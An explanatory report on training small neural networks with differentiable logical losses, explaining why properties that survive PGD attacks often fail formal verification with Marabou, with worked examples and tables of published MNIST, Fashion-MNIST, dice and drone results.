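# Training neural networks with logical losses: why properties that survive attack often fail verification

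## What is being compared when a property is attacked and when it is verified?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, but a good fit does not guarantee that the network obeys a rule on other inputs. For example, a change to an image's pixels too small for a person to notice can change the answer of an otherwise accurate classifier. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing this in 2014.

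One remedy is to train the network to follow the rule. An engineer writes the rule as a logical formula, and a differentiable logic translates the formula into a numerical penalty for breaking the rule. Training then uses gradient descent to reduce this penalty along with the ordinary prediction error. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) make this step part of a cycle of training the network, trying to verify it, and retraining it if verification fails.

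An attack searches for an input that makes the trained network break the rule, while a verifier tries to prove that no such input exists. Their results often differ. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, report that training with any of the existing differentiable logics they compared significantly improved empirical results but did not deliver strong formal guarantees. They draw on *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024), which trained networks with several logics and then ran a verifier on them. The direct evidence is limited to a few studies on small networks, most of them by an overlapping group of researchers around Flinkow, Monahan and Ekaterina Komendantskaya.

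### The form of a property

A property, in this literature, is a logical statement that a network's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated region. (Many papers call it a constraint or a specification.) Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write it as

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

Here f is the network, P is a condition on the input alone, and Q is a condition on the output. P marks out the input region. In their framework it sets a lower and an upper bound on each input coordinate, which gives a box. The commonest region is the box of radius ε around a data point x̂:

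$$B_\varepsilon(\hat x) = \{x : |x_j - \hat x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every coordinate } j\}$$

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, this region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1. All the pixels can change at the same time, so for a 28 by 28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixels, the region is a box with 784 dimensions.

Q can express many kinds of requirement. For ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, a typical Q forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously close. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) requires that a classifier reading the visible faces of a die never report two opposite faces together, and that a clothing classifier score a shirt's true class above every kind of footwear.

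The simplest example to carry along is classification robustness. The network gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. If c is the true class of the picture x̂, the property is

$$\forall x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x),\ \forall i \ne c:\quad f(x)_c \ge f(x)_i$$

The property holds if the network still classifies a picture of a shirt as a shirt after every permitted change. Checking a single picture x is trivial, since one runs the network and compares the scores. All the difficulty comes from requiring the property to hold for every x.

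Strong classification robustness is a related property that requires the true class's output to exceed a fixed threshold. Its name is misleading because it does not always guarantee that the network picks the true class. Casadio and colleagues pointed out that picking the largest score is not differentiable, and that the makers of the differentiable logic DL2 had therefore trained for this property instead. If the outputs are probabilities and the threshold is above one half, the property does imply that the true class has the largest output. The 2026 paper uses it with raw scores, where another class can exceed the threshold by more, so the answer can change while the property still holds. Writing classification robustness as a list of pairwise comparisons, as above, avoids the non-differentiable operation.

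### From a formula to a loss

Gradient descent can't optimize a value that is only true or false, so a differentiable logic replaces it with a number that changes as the network comes closer to satisfying the formula. The logic defines this number first for simple comparisons and then for the words that join them, such as "and". The table shows three such logics. Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 for deep learning in 2019. Gödel logic is an older fuzzy logic, which means it allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Flinkow and colleagues proposed Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) in their 2026 paper. In the table, A and B are the values of two sub-formulas.

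| Logic | Range, and what counts as true | a ≤ b | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 to ∞; true at 0 | max(0, a − b) | A + B | A × B |
| Gödel | 0 to 1; true at 1 | needs a separate mapping into 0 to 1 | min(A, B) | max(A, B) |
| QLL | −∞ to ∞; true at 0 or below | a − b | (1/p) log(e^(pA) + e^(pB)) | −(1/p) log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)) |

Flinkow and Monahan work through the property "5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10", which joins two comparisons with "and". If f(x) = 12, then under DL2 the comparison 5 ≤ 12 contributes max(0, 5 − 12) = 0 to the loss and 12 ≤ 10 contributes max(0, 12 − 10) = 2. The loss is therefore 2, the amount by which the output exceeds the upper bound. At f(x) = 7 both terms are 0, so the loss is 0.

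QLL gives nearly the same number at 12. The two comparisons have the values −7 and 2, and with p = 1 they combine to about 2.0001. The losses differ more where the property holds. At f(x) = 7 the values are −2 and −3, and the QLL loss is about −1.69. It keeps falling as the output moves away from the limits, whereas DL2's loss stays at zero. For Gödel logic, the answer depends on how one maps comparisons to degrees of truth, and *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) leaves that step open in its side-by-side account. If the mapping gave 1 to the lower limit and 0.6 to the violated upper one, the "and" would have the value 0.6. Higher values mean truer here, so training has to raise that value.

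The table of logics in the framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps DL2's "and" and "or", which must be a slip. If "and" were a product, the loss at f(x) = 12 would be 0 × 2 = 0, which DL2 counts as true, even though 12 is above the limit of 10. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), which encodes these logics in a proof assistant, also uses the sum for "and" and the product for "or".

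The experiments include another smooth loss, which Varnai and Dimarogonas devised for signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on signals over time. This loss treats "and" as a weighted average of its parts, where a part's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the least satisfied part.

The DL2 loss at a given point is 0 if and only if the formula holds there. The QLL loss matches the truth of the formula exactly only in the limit of very large p, where "and" becomes a maximum and "or" a minimum, but the networks train with moderate p. If two comparisons both hold with 0.1 to spare, then with p = 1 their "and" is −0.1 + log 2, about 0.59, which is a positive loss for a true formula. "Or" errs in the other direction, so if two comparisons both fail by 0.1, their "or" is about −0.59, which wrongly indicates that the formula holds. For two parts the error is at most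 (log 2)/p. These errors are one reason to score a finished network on whether the property itself holds rather than on its loss.

### What training minimises, and what an attack does

Let θ be the network's weights and write $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ for the logical loss, the penalty that a differentiable logic produces from the property φ. Up to small differences in how papers weight the terms, the training objective is

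$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(\hat x), y) + \lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} \mathcal{L}_\phi(f_\theta(x), y)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary prediction loss on the labelled example. The right-hand term is the logical loss at the worst point of the region. Taking the maximum expresses "for every", because if the worst point has a loss that counts as true, every other point does too, provided that the loss reflects whether the formula is true. The weight λ balances the two terms. In the QLL experiments, Flinkow and colleagues adjusted it during training according to the relative size of the two gradients, and used the same rule for every logic so that none was specially tuned.

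Training only approximates that maximum, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same search that later serves as the attack. PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the input. Starting at the data point or a random point nearby, it computes how the loss would change with each input coordinate, shifts every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the box back into it, and repeats. For the shirt, raising the loss means raising the score of a rival class relative to the true one. The QLL experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) used a variant called AutoPGD, because the strength of plain PGD depends heavily on well-chosen settings, and ran it for 20 steps with 2 restarts.

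If the search reaches a point where Q fails, that point proves the violation, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If the search finds no such point, the conclusion is much weaker. As Flinkow and Monahan put it on a slide, "Not finding a counterexample does not mean there is none!" The search visited only a few dozen of infinitely many points and may have stalled where the loss is flat.

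The same limitation already applies during training. The formula contains a maximum, but gradient descent lowers the loss at the points PGD found, which may not attain that maximum.

### Three ways to score a network

Casadio and colleagues ask whether a trained network satisfies a property, how easily an attacker can find a violation if it does not, and how often an ordinary user would encounter one. They define a measure for each question. Let x̂₁, …, x̂_N be N test inputs, and let 𝟙[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

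*Constraint accuracy* answers the question about the ordinary user. It draws n random points S(x̂ₖ, n) from each region and counts how many satisfy Q:

$$\text{CAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S(\hat x_k,\,n)} \mathbb{1}[Q(f(x))]$$

*Constraint security* replaces the random points with the output A(x̂ₖ) of an attack, and is therefore the share of inputs in whose region the attack finds no violation:

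$$\text{CSec} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[Q(f(A(\hat x_k)))]$$

*Constraint satisfaction* covers the whole region:

$$\text{CSat} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\forall x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x_k):\ Q(f(x))]$$

Constraint accuracy is of little use for judging safety. Casadio and colleagues obtained 100% on one robustness property and more than 98% on another, but set the measure aside because random points in a high-dimensional box seldom hit the difficult violations. They also warn that it has no fixed relation to constraint security, since random sampling can occasionally hit a violation that an attack misses. The older DL2 paper used "constraint accuracy" for what this report calls constraint security.

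Constraint security depends on the attack as well as the network, so a network that scores high against a weak attack may score low against a strong one. Constraint satisfaction cannot be observed directly because it refers to infinitely many inputs. Experiments can instead report *verified satisfaction*, the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that the constraint holds throughout the input's region. The true share may be higher, because some regions may contain no violations even though the verifier did not finish the proof.

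### What a verifier can return

A verifier takes a network with fixed weights and looks for an input in the region that makes Q false. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) casts the shirt example as a question about a single number, the largest amount by which any rival class outscores the true one:

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c}\,\big(f(x)_i - f(x)_c\big)$$

If s stays below zero throughout the box, the property holds. An input with s above zero is a counterexample. (Papers differ on exact ties.)

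Given enough time, a *complete* verifier will either prove the property or return a counterexample. In the constraint-based approach that Albarghouthi describes, the verifier encodes the network and the property as logical constraints, then solves them to decide whether the property holds. Marabou, the tool used to produce most of the figures in this literature, combines linear programming with a solver for logical constraints.

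An *incomplete* verifier gives valid proofs but may fail to prove a true property. It typically computes a guaranteed upper limit on s over the whole box. Suppose the real maximum of s is −0.3. A limit of −0.1 proves the property. A looser limit of 0.4 is also correct, but it proves neither the property nor a violation.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every case only if it has unlimited time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the worst-case amount of computation depends on the number of non-linearities in the network. The most common kind, the ReLU, passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. If a verifier can't tell in advance which will happen, it may have to consider both, and n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Experimenters therefore set a time limit, which was 30 seconds per case in the QLL study.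 With a time limit, a complete verifier has three possible outcomes for a test input: it proves the property for the region, it finds a real violation, which makes the input *refuted*, or it stops with neither, which leaves the input *undecided*.

### Splitting the gap

Verified satisfaction cannot exceed constraint security on the same inputs. If a verifier has proved the property for a region, that region contains no violation. The attack returns only points inside the region, so it cannot find one. Every input with a proof therefore survives the attack, but some inputs that survive may lack a proof.

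The argument holds only when both figures come from the same network, property, radius and test inputs, which published tables do not always provide. One of Flinkow and Monahan's slides on the dice task gives a DL2 network a constraint security of 29.4% under attack and, in the same row, a verified share of 51.5% at radius 4/255. If the conditions matched, the verified share could not be the higher of the two. Both figures correspond to whole numbers of images out of 68 (20 and 35), the size of the dice test set in the QLL paper, so different images are probably not the explanation. The slide gives radii for the verified columns but not for the attack column, and most likely the attack ran at a larger radius, where violations are easier to find.

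For a matched comparison, call the difference between constraint security and verified satisfaction the gap. Let V, R and U be the shares of test inputs that the verifier proves, refutes and leaves undecided, so that V + R + U = 1. Let A be the share that the attack breaks, and suppose for the moment that all of these are among the refuted. Constraint security is then 1 − A, and

$$\text{gap} = (1 - A) - V = (R + U) - A = (R - A) + U$$

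R − A is the share of inputs that have a real violation the attack missed. U is the share of inputs for which nobody yet knows whether a violation exists.

Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, a verifier proves the property for 30, refutes it for 45 and leaves 25 undecided, while the attack finds violations for 20. Constraint security is then 80% and verified satisfaction is 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Half of the gap comes from violations that the attack missed and half from undecided pictures, so the property holds for between 30% and 55% of the pictures. A second network with the same 80% and 30% might have no missed violations and 50 undecided pictures, in which case a faster verifier could close the whole gap without any change to the network.

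The assumption about A can fail, because an attack sometimes breaks an input on which the verifier ran out of time. If 5 of the 20 broken pictures were among the undecided, the attack would have settled those 5 cases. The gap would still be 50 points, but it would consist of 30 missed violations and 20 open cases. So when a paper publishes only the totals, R − A is a lower limit on the missed violations and U is an upper limit on the open cases.

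If the network misclassifies the original picture x̂, classification robustness fails without any perturbation, because x̂ lies in its own region. Such pictures belong to R, and also to A if the attack checks its starting point. Verified satisfaction of this property therefore cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy on the same pictures.

The QLL paper reports the proved and undecided shares, and the refuted share is the remainder. But the attack covered the full test set while verification covered only a fixed random subset of it, and the figures are averages over five training runs, so a split computed from the paper's tables is an estimate.

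## How large are the reported gaps?

When Fischer and colleagues introduced DL2 in 2019, they tested each trained network by attacking it with the same kind of PGD search that had supplied its training inputs. In the 2026 QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues still describe evaluation by attack as the de facto standard in machine learning.

Networks trained with DL2 or a fuzzy logic often survive attack on more than 90% of test inputs, but verifiers can prove the property for far fewer. In the two studies that provide most of the evidence, the gap between these rates was 60 to 95 percentage points for DL2 and every fuzzy logic tested, at the radius used in training. Much of that gap consisted of real violations that the attacks missed.

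### Handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4

Flinkow and colleagues published their comparison of differentiable logics in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025, after a first preprint in July 2024. Their poster about the study describes a verification experiment with three MNIST classifiers. They trained one on the labels alone (the baseline), one with DL2 and one with a fuzzy logic. The property was strong classification robustness.

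This property is a single comparison between the true class's output and a threshold, with no "and" or "or" in it. The fuzzy logics differ only in how they treat such connectives, so one fuzzy network can stand for all of them. In the preprint, Flinkow and colleagues gave the comparison a ≤ b the fuzzy value

$$1 - \frac{\max(a-b,\,0)}{|a|+|b|}$$

This value is 1 when the comparison holds and falls as the relative size of the violation grows. The false statement "21 ≤ 20" is therefore penalised as much as "21,000 ≤ 20,000", whereas DL2 would penalise the second a thousand times more. The group balanced the logical loss against the prediction loss with GradNorm, which adjusts the two weights during training so that neither task is learned much faster than the other.

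The networks were trained at ε = 0.4, a large radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can lighten a black background to 0.4 and darken a white stroke to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between them. Marabou then ran on 500 randomly chosen images, with a 30-second limit for each.

The attack found no violations in the DL2 and fuzzy-logic networks, so both had a constraint security of 100%, compared with 79.68% for the baseline. At the same radius, Marabou proved the property on 73 of 356 images for the DL2 network, 27 of 293 for the fuzzy-logic network and 0 of 500 for the baseline.

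The denominators probably leave out images that Marabou couldn't decide within 30 seconds, although the poster has no note to confirm this. Each network was tested on 500 images, but the baseline's denominator is 444 at radius 0.2 and 500 at radius 0.3. These can't be counts of correctly classified images, because a network's accuracy on the original images doesn't depend on the radius. The radius does affect how many cases Marabou can finish in the time limit.

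On that reading, Marabou proved the property for 73 images on the DL2 network, refuted it for 283 and left 144 undecided. On the fuzzy network, it proved the property for 27 images, refuted it for 266 and left 207 undecided. For both networks, more than half of the 500 images had a violation that the attack had missed.

Under this reading, the poster's figures for verified satisfaction, 20.51% for DL2 and 9.22% for the fuzzy logic, would be shares of the decided images only. As shares of all 500 images, they would fall to 14.6% and 5.4%. If every undecided image satisfied the property, the shares would rise to 43.4% and 46.8%. DL2's range lies entirely within the fuzzy logic's, so we can't tell from this experiment which logic did better at this radius.

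The attack and the verifier were probably run on different sets of images. A score of 79.68% is impossible on 500 images, where each image counts for 0.2%, but it fits the full MNIST test set of 10,000. This matters little for the DL2 and fuzzy networks, because if the attack broke none of the 10,000 images, it also broke none of the 500 that Marabou examined, provided those came from the test set.

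The baseline's result is the best reason to distrust the two scores of 100%. Marabou found a violation in the baseline network for all 500 images, while the attack found one for only about a fifth of the images it tried. If an attack misses about four out of five violations in an ordinary network, its failure to find any in a specially trained network is weak evidence that none exist. The poster reports only one figure for each network and no spread over repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the counts would change with another random seed.

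### Seven tests with repeated training runs

The QLL paper covers more properties. Flinkow and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of every score. They attacked and verified each network at its training radius, and repeated the verification at half that radius.

The researchers kept the networks small so that Marabou could handle them. Each had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, then one hidden fully connected layer and an output layer. ReLUs followed only the first convolution and the hidden layer. Training ran for 100 epochs. They wrote the properties in Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do, and Vehicle passed them to Marabou with the same 30-second limit. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing time, more than twice as long as training.

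There were seven combinations of property and dataset:

- strong classification robustness on MNIST (ε = 0.1, threshold 0.7) and on Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.2, threshold 0.6);
- classification robustness on both datasets (ε = 0.2);
- the clothing and footwear property on Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.1), which also requires a shoe's true class to outscore every kind of clothing;
- two properties of the dice classifier (ε = 4/255, or about 0.016).

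A camera that sees three faces of a die sees one from each pair of opposite faces. The property "Not-Both" forbids the classifier from reporting both faces of a pair, and "Exactly-One" requires it to report exactly one of them.

The study ran DL2 on all seven combinations. It ran four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager) on three of them, namely the two dice properties and classification robustness on MNIST. For the constraint security figures below, the attack worked by increasing the same logical loss that the network had trained with. The baseline has no logical loss, so the researchers attacked it using QLL's loss, and its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

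DL2's results on strong classification robustness are the easiest to interpret. On MNIST, the attack found no violations in any of the five runs, so constraint security was 100.0 ± 0.0%. Marabou proved the property for 24.2 ± 10.3% of the images it examined and left 29.2 ± 19.8% undecided. It found violations for the remaining 46.6%, all of which the attack had missed. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack again found no violations, while Marabou proved the property for 15.2 ± 9.3% of images and refuted it for 67.0%.

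The largest gap in the study is for Gödel logic on classification robustness. The attack found no counterexample for 94.7 ± 1.6% of the MNIST images, yet Marabou did not prove the property for a single image in any run. Only 0.4% of the cases were undecided, so hardly any of the gap can come from unfinished proofs. Nearly all the images were vulnerable, and the attack missed most of them. The other three fuzzy logics had almost the same scores, between 92.3% and 94.3% under attack and 0% proved.

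DL2 did somewhat better on the same task, but its average comes mostly from one of its five runs, each with a different random seed. Verified satisfaction had a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Because the five results can't be negative, these figures imply that the best run reached roughly 46% to 49% and the other four averaged below 2%. Constraint security also varied widely, at 70.4 ± 34.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, DL2 scored 62.1 ± 11.3% under attack and produced no proofs.

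For clothing and footwear, DL2 scored 99.8% both on random samples and under attack. Marabou proved 31.0 ± 19.0% and left 36.6 ± 11.8% undecided, the largest undecided share of any DL2 result in the study. It refuted the remaining 32.4%, so violations that the attack missed account for a little under half of the 69-point gap.

On the dice, networks trained with DL2 and the four fuzzy logics scored far higher under attack than under verification. For Not-Both, constraint security ranged from 95.0% to 97.9%, while verified satisfaction ranged from 11.8% to 13.5%. For Exactly-One, constraint security was 85.8% to 92.2% and verified satisfaction was 2.9% to 5.9%. Marabou refuted the property in at least 82% of cases for every logic and left few cases undecided.

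#### Did the training help at all?

Even when the gap is large, training may have improved the network, just not as much as the attack results suggest. Comparing the network's verified satisfaction with the baseline's is a way to check, because verified satisfaction doesn't depend on any attack.

DL2 clearly helped with strong classification robustness, raising the proved share from 2.0% to 24.2% on MNIST and from 0% to 15.2% on Fashion-MNIST. For clothing and footwear, the share rose from 19.0% to 31.0%, but this 12-point rise is smaller than the standard deviation across DL2's runs. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for the baseline's 19.0%, which is surprising for five separately trained networks. DL2 had no clear benefit on the dice. Not-Both rose from 12.4% to 13.5% and Exactly-One fell from 6.2% to 3.2%, and both differences are well within the standard deviation.

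On Not-Both, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline to every reported digit, including the spreads, in prediction accuracy (83.8 ± 4.7%), proved share (12.4 ± 12.1%) and undecided share (5.6 ± 2.4%). The most likely explanation is that the logical loss barely changed these networks. If so, their constraint security of 95.0% and 97.4% is due to a weak attack, not to training.

Training with DL2 or a fuzzy logic never lowered prediction accuracy by more than 2.4 points compared with the baseline, and in most cases the difference was under one point. Preserving accuracy is desirable in itself, but together with so few proofs, these small differences suggest that the logical term often changed the networks very little.

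#### How far to trust the figures

The paper doesn't give the number of randomly chosen test images that Marabou examined, but the averages suggest about 100 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On those datasets, the averages for DL2 and the baseline are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with five runs over 100 images each. On the dice, their averages fit five runs over all 68 test images. If this inference is right, attack and verification covered the same images on the dice, while the other comparisons have the sampling error of about 100 images. For a proved share near 25%, that error is four or five percentage points in a single run, far too small to explain gaps of 60 points or more.

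A more serious concern is a conflict of interest, because the researchers were comparing their own logic, QLL, with DL2 and the fuzzy logics. Every logic had the same settings, so QLL got no special treatment, but DL2 might have done better with settings chosen for it. The 2025 comparison is a useful check because the group had no logic of its own in that experiment and still found that DL2's verification score was far below its score under attack.

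The researchers also call their experiments "purely demonstrative" and do not claim that they reflect real applications, given the size of the models and datasets and the simplicity of the properties. The percentages describe very small networks on easy images, so they are not estimates for larger systems, whose gaps could be wider or narrower.

### Dice at a larger radius

A gap can also be small because the attack already finds most of the violations. For example, in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained dice classifiers to avoid reporting opposite faces together. They trained at ε = 16/255, four times the radius in the QLL paper, and ran Marabou on a test set of 69 images.

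The DL2 network satisfied the property at every random sample, but its constraint security was only 37.7%, and Marabou proved the property for 0 of 49 images. The networks trained with Gödel logic and with Reichenbach logic, a fuzzy logic that multiplies truth values for "and", each had 7.3% constraint security and 0 of 65 images proved. The baseline had 8.7% constraint security and 0 of 66 images proved.

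Here too, the denominators must leave out undecided images. The baseline, DL2 and Gödel networks have denominators of 66, 49 and 65 but the same prediction accuracy, 91.3%, so misclassified images can't explain the difference. For DL2, this means Marabou refuted the property for 49 images and left 20 undecided. The attack found violations for 43 images and none for the other 26. Of those 26, at least 6 had a violation the attack missed, and at most 20 were undecided.

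The gap is therefore 38 points for DL2 and only 7 for the two fuzzy logics. The fuzzy networks were no safer than the DL2 network; they failed so often under attack that the gap could not be large.

*Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) presents a later version of the dice experiment and reports the number of timeouts. DL2 had a constraint security of 41.2%. At ε = 16/255, Marabou verified no images, and only one timed out. The slides omit the attack radius, but it was most likely 16/255, as with Flinkow and Monahan's dice slide, because the verified share at 4/255 (83.8%) exceeds the constraint security. Assuming a test set of 68 images, as in the QLL paper, 28 survived the attack, and at least 27 of those had a real violation.

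The poster and the slides report DL2 gaps of nearly the same size, 38 and 41 points. On the poster, however, up to 20 of the 26 surviving images may have unfinished proofs, compared with at most one of 28 in the later slides. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how many violations it contains. The difference in unfinished proofs could be due to different networks, a different time limit or a different computer, but neither document gives enough detail to tell.

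### A robot car without a proof

All the results so far come from networks that Marabou could process. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024), the verification itself failed, so there is no gap to measure.

The group wanted a network to find the centre of a track for JetBot, a small robot car with a camera. They photographed a track made of Lego road plates from 385 positions and labelled each picture with the coordinates of the point to steer towards. To make verification easier, they reduced the pictures from 224 by 224 pixels in colour to 112 by 112 in greyscale. The network still had about 234,000 parameters, most of them in its first fully connected layer.

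The property was standard robustness, under which a small change to the picture may move the predicted point by at most δ. The group trained one network on the labels alone and another with the added loss from Gödel logic, using PGD to find counterexamples. The second network satisfied the property far more often during testing. They then tried to prove the property with several tools:

| Tool | Result |
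|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | unsuitable for a network that predicts coordinates, unless modified |
| BaB | error: unsupported operations |
| Reluplex | error: unsupported operations |
| nnenum | unspecified error |
| ERAN | "unknown" after about five seconds |
| NNV | bounds on the output, too wide to prove the property |

The report compares both networks only with the NNV toolbox. For one example picture and a change of at most 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, NNV bounded the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the one trained with the logical loss. The vertical bounds were 19 to 97 and 15 to 97, respectively. These bounds are nearly useless in a picture 112 pixels wide. For a change of up to 0.01, the bounds were 1 to 112 in both directions for both networks.

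Guaranteed bounds can be much looser than the real range of outputs, so the wide bounds don't show that the network is sensitive to small changes in its input, although Bukhari and colleagues take them as a sign that it is. The predicted point might move by two pixels or by fifty. For the same reason, the slightly wider bounds for the network trained with the logical loss don't show that it is less robust.

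The group attributes much of the trouble to the network's design, which included max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, and a final tanh function, which limits the output to a fixed range. Many verifiers support only ReLUs, fully connected layers and convolutions. A network can therefore pass every attack and still be impossible to check with the available tools, and the whole test set then counts as undecided.

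### A gliding drone tested only by sampling and attack

The published scores for the gliding drone also aren't enough to compute a gap, but the study shows how much an attack adds to random sampling. In their framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The controller takes six inputs, including speed and pitch angle, and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descending line. The network is small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

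One property, Lipschitz robustness, requires that when the drone is close to the line, a change in the input changes the output by at most 0.3 times as much. The researchers drew one random point from each test region and also ran PGD with 50 steps and 80 restarts.

| Training | Property holds at random samples | Property holds under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.81% | 0% |
| DL2 | 100% | 71.88% |
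| Fuzzy logic | 100% | 93.75% |

These percentages are all out of 64 cases, so the DL2 network passed at all 64 random points, but the attack found violations in 18 regions. With random sampling alone, the controller would have looked perfect. For the other three drone properties, DL2 also scored 100% on random samples, but between 95.31% and 98.44% under attack.

The improvement came with less accurate steering. Training with DL2 for Lipschitz robustness raised the typical prediction error from 0.00036 to 0.00185. The controller's output only ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, so the error grew from about 3% of that range to about 15%.

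The paper has the same kind of comparison for MNIST, using a property that allows each output to change by at most 0.05 within a radius of 0.3. The baseline satisfied this property on 85.64% of random samples and 0.49% of attacked inputs. DL2 raised these figures to 98.08% and 92.38%.

The researchers ran no verifier on either task. They based their remark that loss-based training gives almost no formal guarantees on the earlier comparison of logics. Kessler and co-authors, who designed the drone controller for a case study in verification, stated its properties differently. In their version, the permitted range of one input depends on another, because being close to a sloping line depends on both height and horizontal position. The framework can't express such a region and uses a box instead. A proof over the original region would not settle whether the property holds over the box, so there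 is still no verification result to compare with the attack scores.

### The results side by side

The table gives results at the training radius in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The shares for the comparison study and the dice poster, both by Flinkow and colleagues, depend on the assumption that the published denominators exclude undecided images. In the rows from their QLL paper, "±" marks the standard deviation over training runs, and the baseline's constraint security was measured using an attack with the QLL loss.

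| Experiment | Logic | Constraint security | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison study: strong classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Baseline | 79.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 79.7 |
| | DL2 | 100 | 14.6 | 56.6 | 28.8 | 85.4 |
| | Fuzzy | 100 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 41.4 | 94.6 |
| Dice poster: no opposite faces, ε = 16/255 | Baseline | 8.7 | 0 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| | DL2 | 37.7 | 0 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 37.7 |
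| | Gödel | 7.3 | 0 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| | Reichenbach | 7.3 | 0 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| QLL paper: strong classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Baseline | 19.3 ± 18.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 83.8 | 14.2 ± 18.1 | 17.3 |
| | DL2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 46.6 | 29.2 ± 19.8 | 75.8 |
| QLL paper: strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Baseline | 1.5 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 1.5 |
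| | DL2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 67.0 | 17.8 ± 6.1 | 84.8 |
| QLL paper: classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Baseline | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 63.2 | 26.4 ± 32.8 | 60.0 |
| | Gödel | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 94.7 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 92.3 ± 5.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 92.3 |
| | Product | 94.3 ± 3.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 94.3 |
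| | Yager | 93.3 ± 2.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 93.3 |
| QLL paper: classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Baseline | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | DL2 | 62.1 ± 11.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 88.0 | 12.0 ± 12.1 | 62.1 |
| QLL paper: clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Baseline | 35.8 ± 11.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 79.2 | 1.8 ± 2.5 | 16.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 32.4 | 36.6 ± 11.8 | 68.8 |
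| QLL paper: Not-Both, dice, ε = 4/255 | Baseline | 56.5 ± 8.1 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 82.0 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 44.1 |
| | DL2 | 95.9 ± 2.4 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 82.1 | 4.4 ± 3.4 | 82.4 |
| | Gödel | 95.0 ± 3.0 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 82.0 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 82.6 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 97.4 ± 2.2 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 82.0 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 85.0 |
| | Product | 96.8 ± 2.2 | 12.9 ± 13.2 | 82.7 | 4.4 ± 3.7 | 83.9 |
| | Yager | 97.9 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 11.3 | 82.0 | 6.2 ± 2.4 | 86.1 |
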